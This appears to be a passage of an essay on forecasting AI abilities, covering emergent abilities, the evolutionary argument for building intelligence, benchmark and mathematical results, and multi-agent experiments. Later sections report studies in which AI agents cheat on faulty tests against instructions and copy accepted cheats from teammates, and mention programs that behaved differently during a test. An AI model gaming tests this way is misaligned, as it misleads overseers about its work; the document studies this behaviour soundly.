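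Patel and colleagues also forecast how well a model would do later in its own training. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, their errors were about half those of existing methods. Their approach takes less compute than hinting because the model only has to read each solution once. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that the loss on correct solutions, a simple measure of how well a model predicts them, ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam no better than chance.

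### Four meanings of "emergent"

People who disagree about emergent abilities often mean different things by "emergent". They may mean that an ability appears suddenly as models grow, that nobody foresaw it, that nobody trained the model for it, or that the model has become organised in a new way internally. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the argument about scoring rules counts against emergence only if emergence is defined by unpredictability. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". A smooth performance curve can't settle whether he is right, because it doesn't show how the parts of a network work together.

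Each of the four can hold without the other three. The survey by Berti and colleagues includes examples of most of them, though for other purposes.

Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into a large amount of web text. Models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, even when each fact appeared thousands of times in training, while larger models learned them. The change was sudden, but they could derive how the threshold depends on model size by assuming that a model uses its limited capacity where it most reduces loss. However, the result concerns memorising facts from the training data, which a model can do without developing a new method.

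An ability can also develop gradually and still be unforeseen. Sun and Wang analysed the scores of thousands of public models and found no sharp jumps on any of 12 tests. Averaging over models trained so differently might hide some jumps, but the overall trend was gradual. Beyond a certain size, though, the gains became unpredictable, and scores on a test of following instructions fell. Developers had trained many of these models to follow instructions, and the result does not require a new internal mechanism.

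GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, without any training for that test. Scores rose smoothly and predictably with model size. The test mainly requires recalling facts, and in another family of models, success on it was closely linked to how often the relevant phrases appeared in the training text. So an ability that nobody trained for can improve gradually and predictably, and rely largely on memory.

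New organisation can develop gradually too. Chen and colleagues studied 20 models in six languages and found that successive generations had a growing share of neurons that respond to every language. Disabling these shared neurons did far more damage than disabling those specific to one language. Developers deliberately train models on many languages, and a steady trend is easy to extrapolate. Of the four meanings, this is the closest to coarse-graining, since a small set of shared neurons may explain much of what the model does. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for abrupt changes directly, using measures taken inside the network that don't depend on test scores.

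### Forecasting a score and forecasting an ability

Hinted laws and proxy metrics forecast scores on existing tests, but a score can be a poor measure of the ability people care about. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists several reasons. A model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the results a lot. A correct forecast of a mathematics score may therefore still mislead people about whether the model can do mathematics.

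Both methods also need solutions to the test questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to write tests that have verified solutions and that the best models can't already pass. They suggest extending hints to long tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this. It could help with tests of hacking ability, where a single attempt by a leading model can cost $3,000 to $5,000, though someone would still have to complete the task first.

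A skill that nobody has thought to test has no score to forecast. Cicala and colleagues, for example, tested whether their evolved programs could calculate polynomials, and only later found that some had also learned to behave differently during a test.

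## What unplanned intelligence implies for forecasts of AI

A forecast of a test score has to start from earlier scores. For most of the history of AI nobody had any for human-level intelligence, so people who wanted to know whether machines could reach it argued from the one case where it had already appeared. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes. In steps, the argument is:

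1. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight.
2. If a blind process managed this, it can't be extraordinarily hard for a search to find intelligence.
3. Engineers can run a better search, because they can choose what to reward and skip whatever they don't need.
4. Therefore engineers can probably build human-level intelligence without first having a theory of it.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two defences of step 3. Some people expect engineers to repeat evolution's search on fast computers. Others expect engineers to find their own methods, and cite evolution only to show that the problem is not too hard. The second defence relies heavily on confidence in the engineers' ability. Someone with enough confidence would expect them to solve even a problem that evolution could not, and then the evolutionary argument adds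 nothing.

### Only successful planets have anyone on them

Step 2 has a less obvious weakness. Perhaps nearly every planet with life eventually produces human-level intelligence, or perhaps only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, because nobody is there to ask on the others. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

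How much it damages the argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand come into existence in rooms 1 to 1,000. One person learns that her room number is 10 or lower and wonders how the coin landed.

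On the self-sampling view, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from the people who exist. A low number was certain if the coin landed heads and had a chance of 10 in 1,000 if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as probable as tails. The self-indication view adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist. Before she learned her room number, that made tails 100 times as probable as heads. The low number exactly cancels this advantage, so she should consider heads and tails equally likely.

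On the self-sampling view, our existence alone gives step 2 no support, because every civilisation observes that it exists, however rare civilisations are. The self-indication view supports step 2 overwhelmingly, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in this view should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times more probable. The same reasoning would make anyone who saw the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us certain that they exist, which seems a good reason not to base a forecast on this view.

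### Octopuses, crows and the time left over

Under the self-sampling view, traits that our own ancestors did not need can still count as evidence. Observers will always find that the traits their existence required evolved at least once, but those traits need not have evolved twice. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another about where they have hidden food. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

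This is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal does not take astonishing luck. It doesn't rule out that nervous systems themselves were very hard to evolve, because all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. They may also have inherited something less visible that made large brains possible, just as the very different eyes of people, octopuses and flies all depend on the same family of light-sensitive proteins. The evidence also doesn't extend to human intelligence, which evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be because the first species to get there occupies the niche that a second would need. Crow intelligence might also be a dead end that could never evolve into ours.

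The physicist Brandon Carter observed that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve. If it usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, that would be a coincidence, since the two processes are unrelated. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that most Earth-like planets become uninhabitable before it evolves.

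But the time left over also limits how many lucky steps evolution can have needed. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared with 1.1 billion left, then among planets that complete all *n* steps, the share that finish this early is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. That is 51 per cent for three hard steps and 21 per cent for seven, but only about one in five billion for a hundred. So evolution probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps. It could still have depended on a few, and each could have been almost arbitrarily improbable, because we can't tell from a planet that completed them how unlikely each one was.

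The evidence from animals and from timing makes step 2 more plausible but does not prove it. This evidence is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the part of the problem that engineers face.

### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. If each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, insects have about 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (Multiplying their figures gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years,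 so even 10³¹ was a century away.

Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of it shaped other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and knew of no good way to choose among these figures. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings.

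Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, used evolution's computation as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop human-level AI. Critics replied that such estimates mostly ignore observer selection. If Earth was one lucky planet among trillions, repeating evolution's search would probably fail, and a reliable method would need the computation of all the unlucky planets too. The figure is therefore an upper bound only if evolving intelligence on Earth did not depend on such luck.

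The estimate also describes a route that developers did not take. By the usual rule of about six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training DeepSeek-V4 took around 10²⁵ operations. A year at 10³¹ operations per second comes to about 3 × 10³⁸, or thirty trillion times as many. The comparison is loose, since DeepSeek-V4 does not match people at everything, but it writes programs and solves mathematical problems that no nonhuman animal can understand. Much of the reduction came from training on text written by people, who had already developed language and arithmetic, so gradient descent did not have to produce them from nothing.

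### More with less

If the argument is right, engineers can build intelligence, so it matters whether systems trained on human text have it or just have many skills. Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A network has an emergent capability if it succeeds at a task using a new, simpler internal description, as the clock network does with its rotations. Emergent intelligence also requires applying a few such descriptions to different kinds of problems, which they summarise as doing "more with less". In their view, a gifted mathematician differs from a huge collection of calculators by explaining more and more with a modest set of ideas.

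In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues thought that language models showed capability at best. They cited Anthropic research that found very complicated mechanisms behind simple answers, and they pointed to how much energy the models use. They also described an experiment in which people and monkeys learned which symbols went together when the pairings depended on a hidden context. Both could work out the context by trial and error, and their brains then represented it in a similar way. But people could reach that representation in minutes if someone told them the rule. Krakauer and colleagues had not seen an instruction reorganise a language model in this way.

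A year of new results is reason to revisit the doubt. Some come from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of turn-based puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the aim, work out the rules and then plan. The test suits the question because its designers care about efficiency as well as success, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains. In the foundation's paper of March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software, which lets a model choose what notes to keep. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

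GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 per cent with an adapter of this kind. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's score, contrary to the conclusion of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Better memory added 37 points, but the model scored 62.7 per cent without it, on a test where its predecessors had scored almost nothing in March.

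Krakauer and colleagues' criterion depends more on how the model played than on how often it won. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, although Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. With the standard software, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the model's score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. The cost fell from about $48,000 to about $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves.

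Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, welcomed the symbolic rules as the kind of thing he had long said AI needed. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also calls the robustness of this ability the key question and regrets that so little is known about how the system works.

### A new construction that people struggle to read

Mathematics is a harder test of whether models can find new ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published, she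 wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that one can check it by looking at a few places. The new code differs from the long code and the short code, two well-known codes that researchers had already tried.

She also found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, and thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. A proof-checking program had verified the result, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. People were not far behind on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof.

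An earlier result comes closer to the use of analogy. In May, an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved on its result within weeks.

These results meet several parts of the criterion. The models solve many kinds of problems, cope with unfamiliar rules, create new concepts and at least sometimes carry an idea from one field to another, so "capability at best" is no longer a fair description of what they can do.

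The results are less informative about economy. The shorthand in the games was compact, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was so badly explained that experts could not follow it, whereas people normally pass on a good idea in a few words. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that its machine-checked version runs to 17.4 million lines of code. Length alone is weak evidence, though, because a proof checker needs every small step, so a short idea can require a long verification.

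The results also don't show what happens inside the models. Krakauer and colleagues point out that any elegant method has a brute-force equivalent that gets the same answers. A model that wrote down a new code may not have a compact representation of it, and might be unable to use it again. Researchers could test this by giving the model other problems that a slightly modified version of the same construction would help solve, then looking for a shared internal mechanism. This matters to forecasters because a model that relies on a few general ideas should be able to apply them to new tasks, while one that relies on a vast collection of separate skills may fail wherever the collection has a gap.

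### What tests of single systems miss

All of this evidence concerns one system working on one problem, but developers increasingly run AI agents in groups that read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem where one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

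Among agents using a model called gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too.

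Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and labelled nothing as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

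In another experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves. One reason may be that a teammate's cheat showed them how to pass the faulty test, which honest code always failed. Approval also mattered, since adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

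The habit of cheating did not always last. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. So the agents had not acquired a lasting goal of cheating. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

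Vaid's tasks were all of one kind, and the first cheat was usually planted, so the percentages should not be applied to real workplaces. But similar cheating has happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs spreading among agents through a shared library. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about an incident involving a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged them more than it turned honest agents into cheats.

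Developers can predict some of a group's behaviour by testing a single agent. Showing the agent a record that contains one accepted cheat could reveal most of what Vaid found about exposure. An ordinary test of a single system would miss this because it gives the agent a clean record and no colleagues. Predicting how far a cheat will spread also requires knowing who sees whose work, and may require running the network.

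### Whether, when and with what goals

Natural selection produced brains, so intelligence doesn't require a designer, but this doesn't show how often such a search succeeds. The success of trained networks is better evidence for a forecaster because observer selection doesn't affect it. People would be here to ask the question whether or not gradient descent had worked. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that engineers don't need a theory of intelligence to build systems that solve very difficult problems. But these networks learned from human text, so their success doesn't show that a blind search would produce such systems by itself. Programs that evolved in a soup of random bytes can so far only compute polynomials. Training also may not produce every remaining human ability.

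Evolution doesn't help forecasters predict dates, because an estimate that spans 13 orders of magnitude, before a correction of up to 25 more, fits almost any year. The trend in recent systems is a better guide, and for existing tests forecasters can use methods such as hinted scaling laws. Experts have still predicted individual results poorly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at a dinner in November whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. A few days later came a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving any lower limit above 2 for this exponent to be much easier than settling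 P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

These surprises are a reason to take early dates seriously, but they come from mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. Marcus expects models to do best in such fields and to have more trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. A forecaster who applies the pace of mathematics to management or medicine assumes that someone will find an equally good way to score work in those fields.

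No step in the evolutionary argument is about goals. Engineers who guide a search choose what it rewards, but the network may still learn to pursue something else, as happened in CoinRun. Human evolution shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is. The argument from usefulness is a reason to expect AI systems to become more persistent within long tasks, but not a reason to expect them to have goals that outlast those tasks.

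Vaid's results also show a practical difficulty in forecasting, since the same weights behaved very differently alongside different agents. A forecast of behavior has to specify the model, its instructions, its memory and the other agents. Someone who had tested gpt-5.6-luna alone could have predicted that it would rarely cheat, and would have been badly wrong as soon as one accepted cheat appeared in the shared record.
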